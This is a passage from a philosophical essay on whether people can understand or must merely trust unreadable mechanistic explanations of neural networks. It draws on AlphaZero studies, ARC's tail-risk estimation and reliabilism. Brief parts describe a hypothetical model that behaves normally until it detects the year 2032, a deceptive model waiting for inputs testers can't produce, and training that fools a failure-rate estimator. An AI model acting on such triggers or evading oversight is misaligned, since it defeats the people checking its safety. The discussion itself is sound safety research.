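Those employees would be better off if they could learn to follow the replies they pass on. An account that nobody can read today might become readable, because intelligibility depends on people's skills, and people can learn new ones. A ten-year-old who can't follow a calculus proof may be able to at twenty, but a dog never will, even with training. People might likewise learn to read the account in the test case, or it might stay beyond them however much they train.

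### The optimistic view

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism implies that people are like the child. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class", and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people help, including as much time as they need, memory aids and good, concise explanations. Under the principle, a network may use concepts that people don't have yet, but it doesn't depend much on *alien concepts*, which no explanation could make comprehensible to a person.

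Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that mechanistic interpretability depends on the principle, but their claim requires only the weak form. They argue that researchers who can't understand most of a network's concepts have no obvious way to proceed. This is convincing if people have to read the explanations. But their own definition of a mechanistic explanation doesn't require that people can read it, only that it concern the network itself, refer to real things, trace causes step by step and be open to refutation. An unreadable account could meet all these requirements, with a program testing it, so ARC's plan could still work if the principle were false.

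Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no arguments for the principle and invite others to prove or refute it. They do mention an analogy, based on the work of the physicist David Deutsch. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can. Perhaps minds of a certain kind can likewise understand whatever other minds of that kind understand. But a person with enough pencils and paper could carry out every step of a network's calculation without learning why the network gives its answer. Universal understanding would have to be more than universal calculation, and nobody has worked out what it would be. Nobody has defined the "explanatory complexity class" either. If it contained only the intelligences that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition.

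A more promising idea is that all sufficiently large neural systems end up with the same concepts, at least if they share an environment or a task. The gap between networks' concepts and people's should then shrink as networks grow. AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games, provides some evidence for this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the network's internal representations and human chess concepts. The principle would hold even without this convergence if people could learn a network's concepts from a good explanation, including concepts they would never have formed themselves.

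Hilary Putnam argued that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so well without being at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend his argument to neural networks, mainly to show that the networks contain something real to explain. A network that does well on new data has probably picked out real patterns in the world, and people live in the same world, so they might be able to learn those patterns too. But a real pattern can still be too complex for a person to follow. For example, tomorrow's rain may depend on ten thousand small influences, none of which matters much alone.

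Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect a readable explanation to be fairly short. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of inputs. An explanation could meet these conditions and still be far too long for a person to read. For a trillion-parameter network, a length equal to the square root of the number of parameters would be a million symbols, about as long as a long novel, but a length equal to the number of parameters to the power of 0.99 would be about 760 billion symbols.

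The account in the test case is as long as the weights, so it doesn't meet that condition. An optimist has to hope that a much shorter explanation exists, though it could be very hard to find. ARC still has no full explanation of a network with 432 parameters.

### Reasons for pessimism

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a very large network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while people can work comfortably with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model instead. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem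 would have been solved ages ago.

A paragraph is too strict a limit, because people can understand things they can't hold in mind all at once. A doctor, for example, draws on years of reading. Someone who read a book of half a million characters every week for forty years would take in about a gigabyte. That is only a thousandth of a terabyte, so the objection still holds in a weaker form. But it counts more against objectual understanding of a whole network than against understanding why the network does some particular thing. A sentence can explain why a paper label on an apple misled CLIP without containing enough information to build CLIP.

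Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from past research. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to perform one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's signals into separate features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that networks may not use a neat set of concepts that humans can understand. One would expect the same results, though, if people could learn the concepts but the tools for finding them were still poor.

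Experiments with altered photographs give more direct evidence that networks rely on patterns people don't notice. Researchers can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference but a network calls it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made a training set of such pictures and labeled each one with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels looked like mistakes. Yet a new network trained on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, unaltered photographs. It could only have learned this from the slight alterations, so they must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

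Later work complicated this result. In the same year, Preetum Nakkiran showed that alterations containing no useful patterns can also fool a network, so some of these mistakes are just flaws. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures, neither of which looked anything like a cat, and asked which was more cat-like. People chose the picture altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and did so more often than chance would predict. They are apparently somewhat sensitive to these patterns, even though they can't describe them.

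In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that people will not be able to reason about such examples. They add that nobody knows how to reason about why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. But people may be able to understand a pattern they can't see. Engineers understand radio waves very well, though nobody can see them, because they can measure them and have a theory of how they behave. Nobody has a comparable theory of the patterns in the altered photographs, and it's not obvious that one exists.

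### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach some of AlphaZero's concepts to four of the world's best chess players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play. The researchers compared the line it chose with worse lines it had considered. They counted a pattern in its internal signals as a candidate concept if the pattern was stronger all the way along the chosen line than in the worse ones. To find difficult concepts, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

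Very few candidate concepts reached the grandmasters. The researchers first tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, and dropped 97.6 percent of them at this stage. They then dropped 27 percent of the rest because those concepts didn't seem more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

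Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They began by looking for the best move in four positions per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally tried four new positions per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
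| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of the first positions, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero moved it to another square first, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour gives Black an extra pawn move, but the move weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen and still have the better position. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four positions for the concept, but did so in two of the four new ones.

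The results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Together, the four players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 afterwards. The new positions may have been easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to its style. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new position afterwards.

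The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected only concepts that another network could learn. This selection might make the share look higher than it is, or lower, since a grandmaster might understand a concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero failed to learn.

A larger experiment suggests that people can easily learn some strategies that they would almost never discover on their own. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which they collected points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers divided the players into populations of five generations, and players after the first generation could choose someone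 from the previous generation to learn from.

In the 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In another 15 populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had found it through practice. People in nine of these populations were still using it in the last generation, and by then they had only other people to learn from. When asked to describe their approach, about 30 to 50 percent of people in each later generation mentioned accepting losses.

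This strategy can be stated in a sentence, and Brinkmann and colleagues designed the game so that people could learn it. They contrast this with AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. Scientists use AlphaFold as a tool but have not gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold.

### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from example puzzles, without definitions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version of the study published in 2025, Schut and colleagues write that these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. They describe one, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board. A reader of the account would need more than examples or a rough label, because its statements combine many concepts, and nobody could follow a statement in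 which each concept was replaced by a set of chess puzzles.

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for AI models' concepts. They think people and models divide up the world differently, so familiar words can be misleading. For example, researchers once found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well. It probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out, and an unfamiliar name would remind readers of this. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words may always be possible, but they compare relying on such descriptions to having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention it. Without the word "house", people also couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

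They tested the idea on Gemma, one of Google's language models. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of the length a user had asked for. Another made its answers more varied. Normally, when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answers 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20 percent chance of including the right one. With this second word, it needed far fewer guesses.

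These words express human wishes to a model. To read the account, people would need words that express a model's concepts to them, and Hewitt and colleagues tried only one. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to stand for whatever Gemma scored highly. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 when the prompt asked for the opposite. The researchers noticed that a "good" recipe for tiramisu was effusive, while Gemma refused to give a very bad one.

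They did not test whether people could learn what the word meant. They acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that new words help with concepts just beyond what people already understand. An engineer could replace the label "group 7" with a pleasant new word and still not know what the program was referring to.

### Reading a summary instead

Even with the right words, a trillion-symbol account would be too long, so people would probably read a summary. A summary leaves things out, so someone has to choose how precise it should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". They add, crediting Nora Belrose, that one also has to choose how to measure precision.

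In the test case, the choice of measure matters. Suppose a summary correctly predicts the network's answer for 99.9 percent of inputs. It is wrong about 1,000 inputs in every million, while the network fails on only four, so the summary could be wrong about all the failures. The summary "this network never fails" scores even higher, at 99.9996 percent, but leaves out everything the engineers want to know. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that compression loses rare cases, and that risks often arise in those cases. To avoid this, the engineers would have to measure precision on the failures and accept a summary that is crude about nearly everything else.

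A summary can also help people understand a network even if it is strictly false. Suppose the summary is that the network always reads dates with the month first. This isn't quite true, because the network reads 25/12 correctly. But an engineer who believes it will rightly expect trouble with 3/4, and will know how to prevent it. A complete list of the clues the network uses to interpret dates might help her less. Philosophers call such deliberate simplifications idealisations. Scientists use them because they bring out features that would otherwise be hard to notice. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, report broad agreement that the value of idealisations doesn't lie in their accuracy.

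An idealisation is harmless only if its errors don't matter for the question at hand. The engineer can't judge this herself without reading the account, but a program could compare the summary's predictions with the account's and show her where they differ.

Oh and Jin's argument about a different situation shows why this comparison might not be enough. They consider scientists who train a network to predict something in the world, such as a disease, and then explain the network to learn about the disease. The scientists can check that the network's predictions are right and that the explanation matches the network. Neither check shows whether the way the network makes its predictions matches how the disease works. Improving the checks doesn't help, because a network can predict every outcome correctly and still work differently from the disease.

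Oh and Jin conclude that the explanation can support objectual understanding of the disease but not explanatory understanding, which would require knowing how the disease actually arises. Objectual understanding is less demanding because the connections a person grasps may be only probabilistic. The scientists still need other support to reach it, such as an established theory or further experiments.

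Their conclusion is about the disease, not the network, which a faithful explanation can still describe accurately. But a summary that has only passed a test of its predictions has a similar weakness. It could match the account on every failure and be wrong about the reasons for all of them. The engineers would then have some objectual understanding of their network, because they would know which kinds of input tend to go with failure, but they would not understand why it fails. To help them understand why, the program would also have to check the steps in the summary against those in the account.

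### Which obstacles learning could remove

Learning is most likely to help when a reader lacks concepts. The grandmasters picked up at least parts of some concepts from a few examples, and the players in the points game learned a strategy that hardly anyone would have thought of. But a person who learned ten new concepts every day for forty years would learn only about 146,000. If the account used millions of concepts, people might be able to learn any one of them but never enough to read the whole account.

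Practice helps much less with an entangled account, because a reader can't learn it one piece at a time. People could learn better units the way they learn any new concept, but a person or program would first have to find those units, and they may not exist.

Learning to read the account wouldn't make it any shorter than a trillion symbols, but people could share the work. Ten thousand readers who each took in one symbol a second for eight hours a day would finish in under ten years, each having read a ten-thousandth of the account. Engineers can divide up an airliner this way because one of them can understand the landing gear without knowing much about the radar. Dividing the account would work only if its parts also made sense separately. If they didn't, the readers couldn't usefully combine what they had read, and people would have to rely on a summary.

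## What is lost if nobody can read the account

If people never learn why the network fails, either from the account or from summaries of it, how much they lose depends on why they wanted an explanation.

### What the account can still do

An unreadable account can still give engineers assurance about a property they can state, though a proof gives more assurance than a mechanistic estimate.

The engineers can still predict what the network will do, as long as they have the program and know what to ask. A hospital that wants to know how many mistakes to expect next year needs a number, which the program can calculate.

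It is harder to say whether repair requires a readable account. The Alignment Research Center plans to train the model to lower its estimated rate of catastrophes, rather than expecting people to find and fix the faulty part of the network. Nobody would have to know what was wrong, just as nobody has to know which weights to change in ordinary training.

Training could lower the estimated failure rate without lowering the true rate. Suppose a failure requires two conditions, each of which holds for one input in a thousand, and the estimator correctly treats them as independent. The estimate is one in a million. Training then halves how often each condition holds but makes them always occur together. If the estimator still assumed independence, its estimate would fall to one in four million, while the true rate would rise to one in 2,000. Winer says the estimator must be robust against this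 kind of pressure, and ARC hopes to achieve this by monitoring training. If that works, an unreadable account is enough to repair any fault that people can describe to the program.

### A harm outside the specification

Suppose the network in the test case answers patients' questions about their medicines after they leave hospital. The engineers define a failure as an answer that recommends more than the maximum safe dose. The program correctly calculates from the account that this happens four times in a million answers.

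The network has also learned to tell some patients that they can stop taking a drug once they feel better. This is dangerous for people with epilepsy, because stopping their medicine suddenly can cause a seizure. The network gives dangerous advice of this kind in one answer out of a thousand, 250 times as often as it recommends an overdose. None of these answers counts as a failure, so they don't affect the certified rate. Training against the estimate could make the problem worse, because the network could learn to avoid overdoses by telling patients to take fewer doses.

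A pharmacist who could read the account might notice that part of the calculation pushes the answer towards stopping the medicine when a patient writes "I feel better". This would alarm her even if she had only wanted to know about overdoses. But she might miss it, because a good explanation of the overdose rate leaves out whatever doesn't affect overdoses.

In this example, people don't really need the account, because a pharmacist who read 5,000 of the network's answers would almost certainly find some of the bad advice. But if the network gave bad advice only once in ten million answers, she would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing it. Readability therefore matters most for harms that are too rare to observe and that nobody has thought to specify.

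ARC hopes to catch some of these harms without a reader through mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a program would flag an output that looks good for a different reason than usual. But Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. Even if it worked, it might not help the hospital. If the network gave the same advice throughout training, and whoever scored its answers approved of it, the advice would not be an anomaly.

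An AI reader that knew some medicine could do better than the program, because the engineers could ask it to report anything harmful. They would then rely on its idea of harm, and people would have to judge whether that idea was close enough to their own.

### Where people still have to judge

The same problem arises in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) scheme, where people have to decide which behaviour counts as catastrophic because no fact about the network settles it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything like a doomsday device. ARC counts behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, which includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

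They also have to decide how to weigh missed catastrophes against false alarms. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) describes the same choice in medicine. A classifier that misses fewer tumours tends to raise more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

ARC admits that it doesn't know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector. Its default plan is to use a weaker AI model that people trust. This model would have extra time to examine each of the stronger model's suggestions, could question the stronger model and run experiments, and could flag anything it didn't understand. If it had even a small chance of recognising a catastrophe, a sensitive enough estimator could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. But the estimate would leave out any kind of harm that the detector had no chance of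 recognising, such as the advice to stop taking a drug. ARC thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at finding a specification worth estimating, so it has given the detector low priority. Winer now says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

People also have to choose which inputs matter. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A failure rate calculated for inputs from 2026 could be practically zero and give no warning. ARC suggests widening the distribution with random noise, or having testers design a process that generates difficult inputs and estimating how often it would succeed. It concedes that a deceptive model could wait for something the testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Ordinary systems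 have a less dramatic version of this problem. Buijsman's *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* discusses AI systems that are reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over all possible ones, so calling a system "reliable" means little unless someone specifies the range.

Finally, people have to decide whether to trust the checker. Mathematicians faced this question in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. A computer had checked more cases than any person could survey. Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026) notes that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. The engineers could be in a similar position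 with a trillion-symbol account if the checker were a short program that a person could read.

So people still need to be able to read at least the definition of a failure, the description of the inputs, and the rules the program uses to get its number from the account. For an estimate, those rules include when the program may treat two quantities as independent. None of this has to get longer as networks grow. For example, "The network recommends an unsafe dose at most four times in a million" is the same claim whether the network has ten parameters or a trillion.

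ARC's detector would itself be an AI model, and a realistic description of the inputs might be one too, so people couldn't read either line by line. They could still read the instructions the detector was supposed to follow and several thousand examples of what it had flagged and passed, especially borderline cases. The engineers could use another program to certify the detector, but that program would need its own definition of harm to compare the detector with. At some point, people have to read and agree to a definition, and a longer account of the network can't replace that definition.

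### The case for relying on the result

People can reasonably believe the result of a calculation they can't follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this claim for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. Their view, computational reliabilism, builds on Alvin Goldman's theory, which applies to any reliable way of forming beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but you can't expect the same from a bad machine that made a good cup by luck.

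Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can also test whether different models agree, consider how well the methods have worked in the past, and draw on expert knowledge. One group tested agreement by comparing two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the regional model, 5 to 10 percent more of the population fell ill, which the researchers could explain by its assumption that people mix evenly.

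The engineers could collect similar evidence. They could compare the program's estimates for common failures with actual counts, or write a second estimator that works in a different way. In Goldman's theory, they wouldn't need to know that the program was reliable, as long as it was. Durán and Formanek, by contrast, think researchers should be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. These reasons may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

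People already depend on many things they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni mention that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and that the same is still true of lithium. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses the protein network AlphaFold2 as an example of an opaque system that scientists can rely on without the kind of trust they place in colleagues. Ortmann is replying to *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, in which Koskinen (2023) argues that scientific collaboration requires trust between people who can be held accountable, and that opaque AI disrupts it. A colleague has to answer for a wrong calculation, but nobody can vouch for everything an opaque network learned in training, because nobody knows all of what it learned.

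This disagreement affects who is to blame if the engineers' number is wrong, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. When people only need a stated failure rate, reliability seems enough. The stakes may matter, though. *The epistemic cost of opacity* (2025) argues that in high-stakes medical cases, opacity can prevent doctors from gaining knowledge from even a reliable system's outputs.

Reliability also has to mean more than accuracy. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 ID photographs. It was about 95 percent accurate. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's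 output justifies believing that someone is a criminal. On his view, an algorithm's reliability depends on methods, expertise and scientific standards outside it, and these don't support judging people by their faces.

Durán adds that looking inside the network would help little, since its inner workings only show how it reached its classifications. This seems too pessimistic. Someone who discovered that the network was responding to a difference in how the two sets of photographs were taken would have a very good reason to reject its classifications. Durán acknowledges that a defender of transparency could make a similar reply. The hospital's network has the same defect as the face classifier, because people are tempted to use an accurate figure about one thing (overdoses, or photographs) to draw a conclusion about another.

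### The case for looking inside

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that philosophers shouldn't settle for treating opaque systems as instruments that happen to work. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second and computers keep only 100 of them. Physicists have considered using neural networks to sort the collisions faster, but some have called this "a nightmare" because they want to be able to check why a system throws a collision away. If it discards a kind of collision that nobody expected, they may never learn that such collisions occur.

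Creel separates three things a person might know about such a system: which algorithm it follows, how its code carries out that algorithm, and what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. Someone can know any one of these without the others. The engineers don't know what algorithm their network has learned, but they could know all three about the checker. The third is easy to forget, but cosmic rays can corrupt the data of telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody would find such an error by reading the code. The engineers should likewise make sure the checker ran on the network they are actually using.

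Creel also argues that transparency helps people find errors. Cosmologists once ran the same calculation with two standard software packages and discovered coding errors unknown to their field. The example supports Durán and Formanek as much as it supports Creel, because the researchers noticed the problem by comparing results, which they could have done with two unreadable programs. But to make the packages agree, they had to examine the code, including how accurately it calculated integrals. Comparing two unreadable accounts can reveal that one must be wrong, but people then need another program to find out which one and why.

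An unreadable account does much worse at giving reasons to the people a network affects. Creel reports that doctors often distrust and ignore diagnostic systems that don't explain their diagnoses, even ones shown to reduce errors. She also describes software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, partly from the number of previous arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same offences, the scores will be biased against that group. A defendant can object to this bias only if he knows the software counted his arrests. Creel reads the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

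The program could help the defendant a little. It might calculate that his score would have been low if he had had one arrest fewer, so he would know what to challenge, provided that the factors have names he recognises. But it wouldn't explain why arrests should count against him. Somebody has to justify that decision, and showing that the account is correct doesn't justify it. Similarly, if a patient had a seizure after the hospital's network recommended that she stop taking her medicine, she would learn nothing about her case from the overdose rate.

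People would also find it hard to apply what the account contains to their next network. Under the matching sampling principle, each network needs its own account. Programs might reuse parts of the old account, which might improve the next network, but people could only repeat the procedure. If they had instead learned that the network misreads dates because most of its training text was American, they could add British text next time, even if the new network had a completely different design. They could also warn other companies in one sentence.

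Ratti's idea of epistemic control helps explain why opacity does more damage for some purposes than for others. For Ratti, scientists control a tool to the extent that it meets standards they accept (tracking) and some of them can follow how it reaches its results (tracing). In cancer research, biologists can't turn a large network into an explanation of how a tumour develops, because they can't match its parts to genes and biological processes. But they keep the control they need to sort tumours into types with it, because they can compare those types with clinical and laboratory measurements.

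But Ratti also warns that tools influence what scientists aim for. Biologists who rely on neural networks may come to put prediction and classification ahead of explanation, because the networks are good at those tasks. Similarly, if the engineers' program can measure only the failures they have specified, they may gradually stop looking for others, and nobody would be responsible for considering patients who stop taking their medicine.

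### What the two sides disagree about

Heidari and Mohseni make the most general argument that people need to keep understanding science. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. They hold that an indispensable aim of science is a lasting, shared human understanding of the world. By this they mean that people can explain, challenge and reject scientific claims, and keep the skills to do so without depending entirely on a particular AI system.

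They distinguish findings that are merely verified from findings that are also understood, but don't conclude that people should refuse to use the merely verified ones. A hospital could use a treatment nobody can explain if it works in clinical trials. A paper would have to disclose whether any human can explain why its result holds, and so would any later argument that relies on the result. Researchers would then try to understand the most important findings first, especially those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. The engineers' failure rate would count as verified at best, which seems sensible because a regulator who saw that label would know not to read "certified" as "understood".

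One objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding of their tools. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually had that understanding, and that people still judged the results. But AI can take over the whole process, including the criticism that would normally expose its errors.

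Heidari and Mohseni can agree with reliabilists that the engineers may use their number, but the two sides disagree about what else people should want. Reliabilism is a theory of when a belief is justified, and a sufficiently well-tested program may fully meet its standard. Heidari and Mohseni also want people to be able to decide together what to do, and they think people can't contest or correct what they don't understand. No amount of testing would settle this disagreement, because it is about what science is for.

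Part of the disagreement, however, is over the factual question of whether people can establish that a system is reliable if none of them understands it. Heidari and Mohseni argue that checking whether an AI system stays accurate in a new area, or pursues human aims, requires something that doesn't rest wholly on the system itself. Durán and Formanek's list supports them to some extent. Experts contribute to reliability by judging whether the assumptions are sound and whether a result falls in the expected range, as they did with the epidemic, and this takes some understanding of the subject. When failures are common, comparing results with actual counts can replace such judgement, but there may be nothing to count when a failure happens once in a billion uses. The engineers could compare several programs, but the programs might share a mistake. Reliabilism therefore justifies relying on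 the program much better for common failures than for the rare ones that ARC most wants to estimate.

### Whether understanding is worth having for its own sake

Even if programs could do everything else, people might miss understanding for its own sake. In an interview quoted by Crooked Timber (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao compares AI tools to a helicopter that drops you at your destination, so that you "miss all the benefits of the journey itself". Some of these benefits are practical, such as skills that help with the next problem. Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard claim that understanding also has a value of its own that mere knowledge lacks.

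The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes Kvanvig's best-known example, in which a reader learns from a book how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Everything she believes about the subject is true, and she can answer any relevant question. Kvanvig thinks she understands the subject because she grasps how the facts fit together, even if her beliefs are true only by luck and therefore don't count as knowledge. Pritchard agrees that she understands without knowing if she happened to pick a reliable book from a shelf of unreliable ones, but he says she doesn't understand if the book was a collection of rumours that happened to be true.

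Pritchard explains the value of understanding by treating it as an achievement. According to Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, he holds that understanding why something is so always involves a strong cognitive achievement, which roughly means succeeding through one's own ability, either by overcoming a serious obstacle or by using considerable skill. Knowledge needn't involve this, because one can get it just by asking the right person. In *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value* (2008), Pritchard also argues that understanding is the proper goal of inquiry. On his view, the engineers have found out how often their network fails, but they haven't reached the goal of asking why it fails, which is to understand it.

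Khalifa holds that understanding takes no abilities beyond those needed to know an explanation. If he is right, knowing an explanation well is just as much of an achievement, so understanding has no special value of this kind beyond that of the knowledge it consists of. It's also doubtful that understanding always takes much skill. Grimm, for example, understands why his eyes water when he chops an onion, but this doesn't deserve praise.

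This dispute makes little difference for the engineers, who lack both the achievement Pritchard describes and the explanatory knowledge Khalifa describes. If either is valuable in itself, no improvement to the program can provide it, because people would have to do the understanding themselves.

How much this loss matters probably depends on the network. Few people would mind never understanding a spam filter. A network that proves theorems is different, because mathematicians have long thought that a proof should help people understand as well as certify that a theorem is true. But a patient choosing between two neural networks used in hospitals would be right to prefer the safer one, even if nobody understood it and everybody understood the other, provided that "safer" covers all the harms she would care about.
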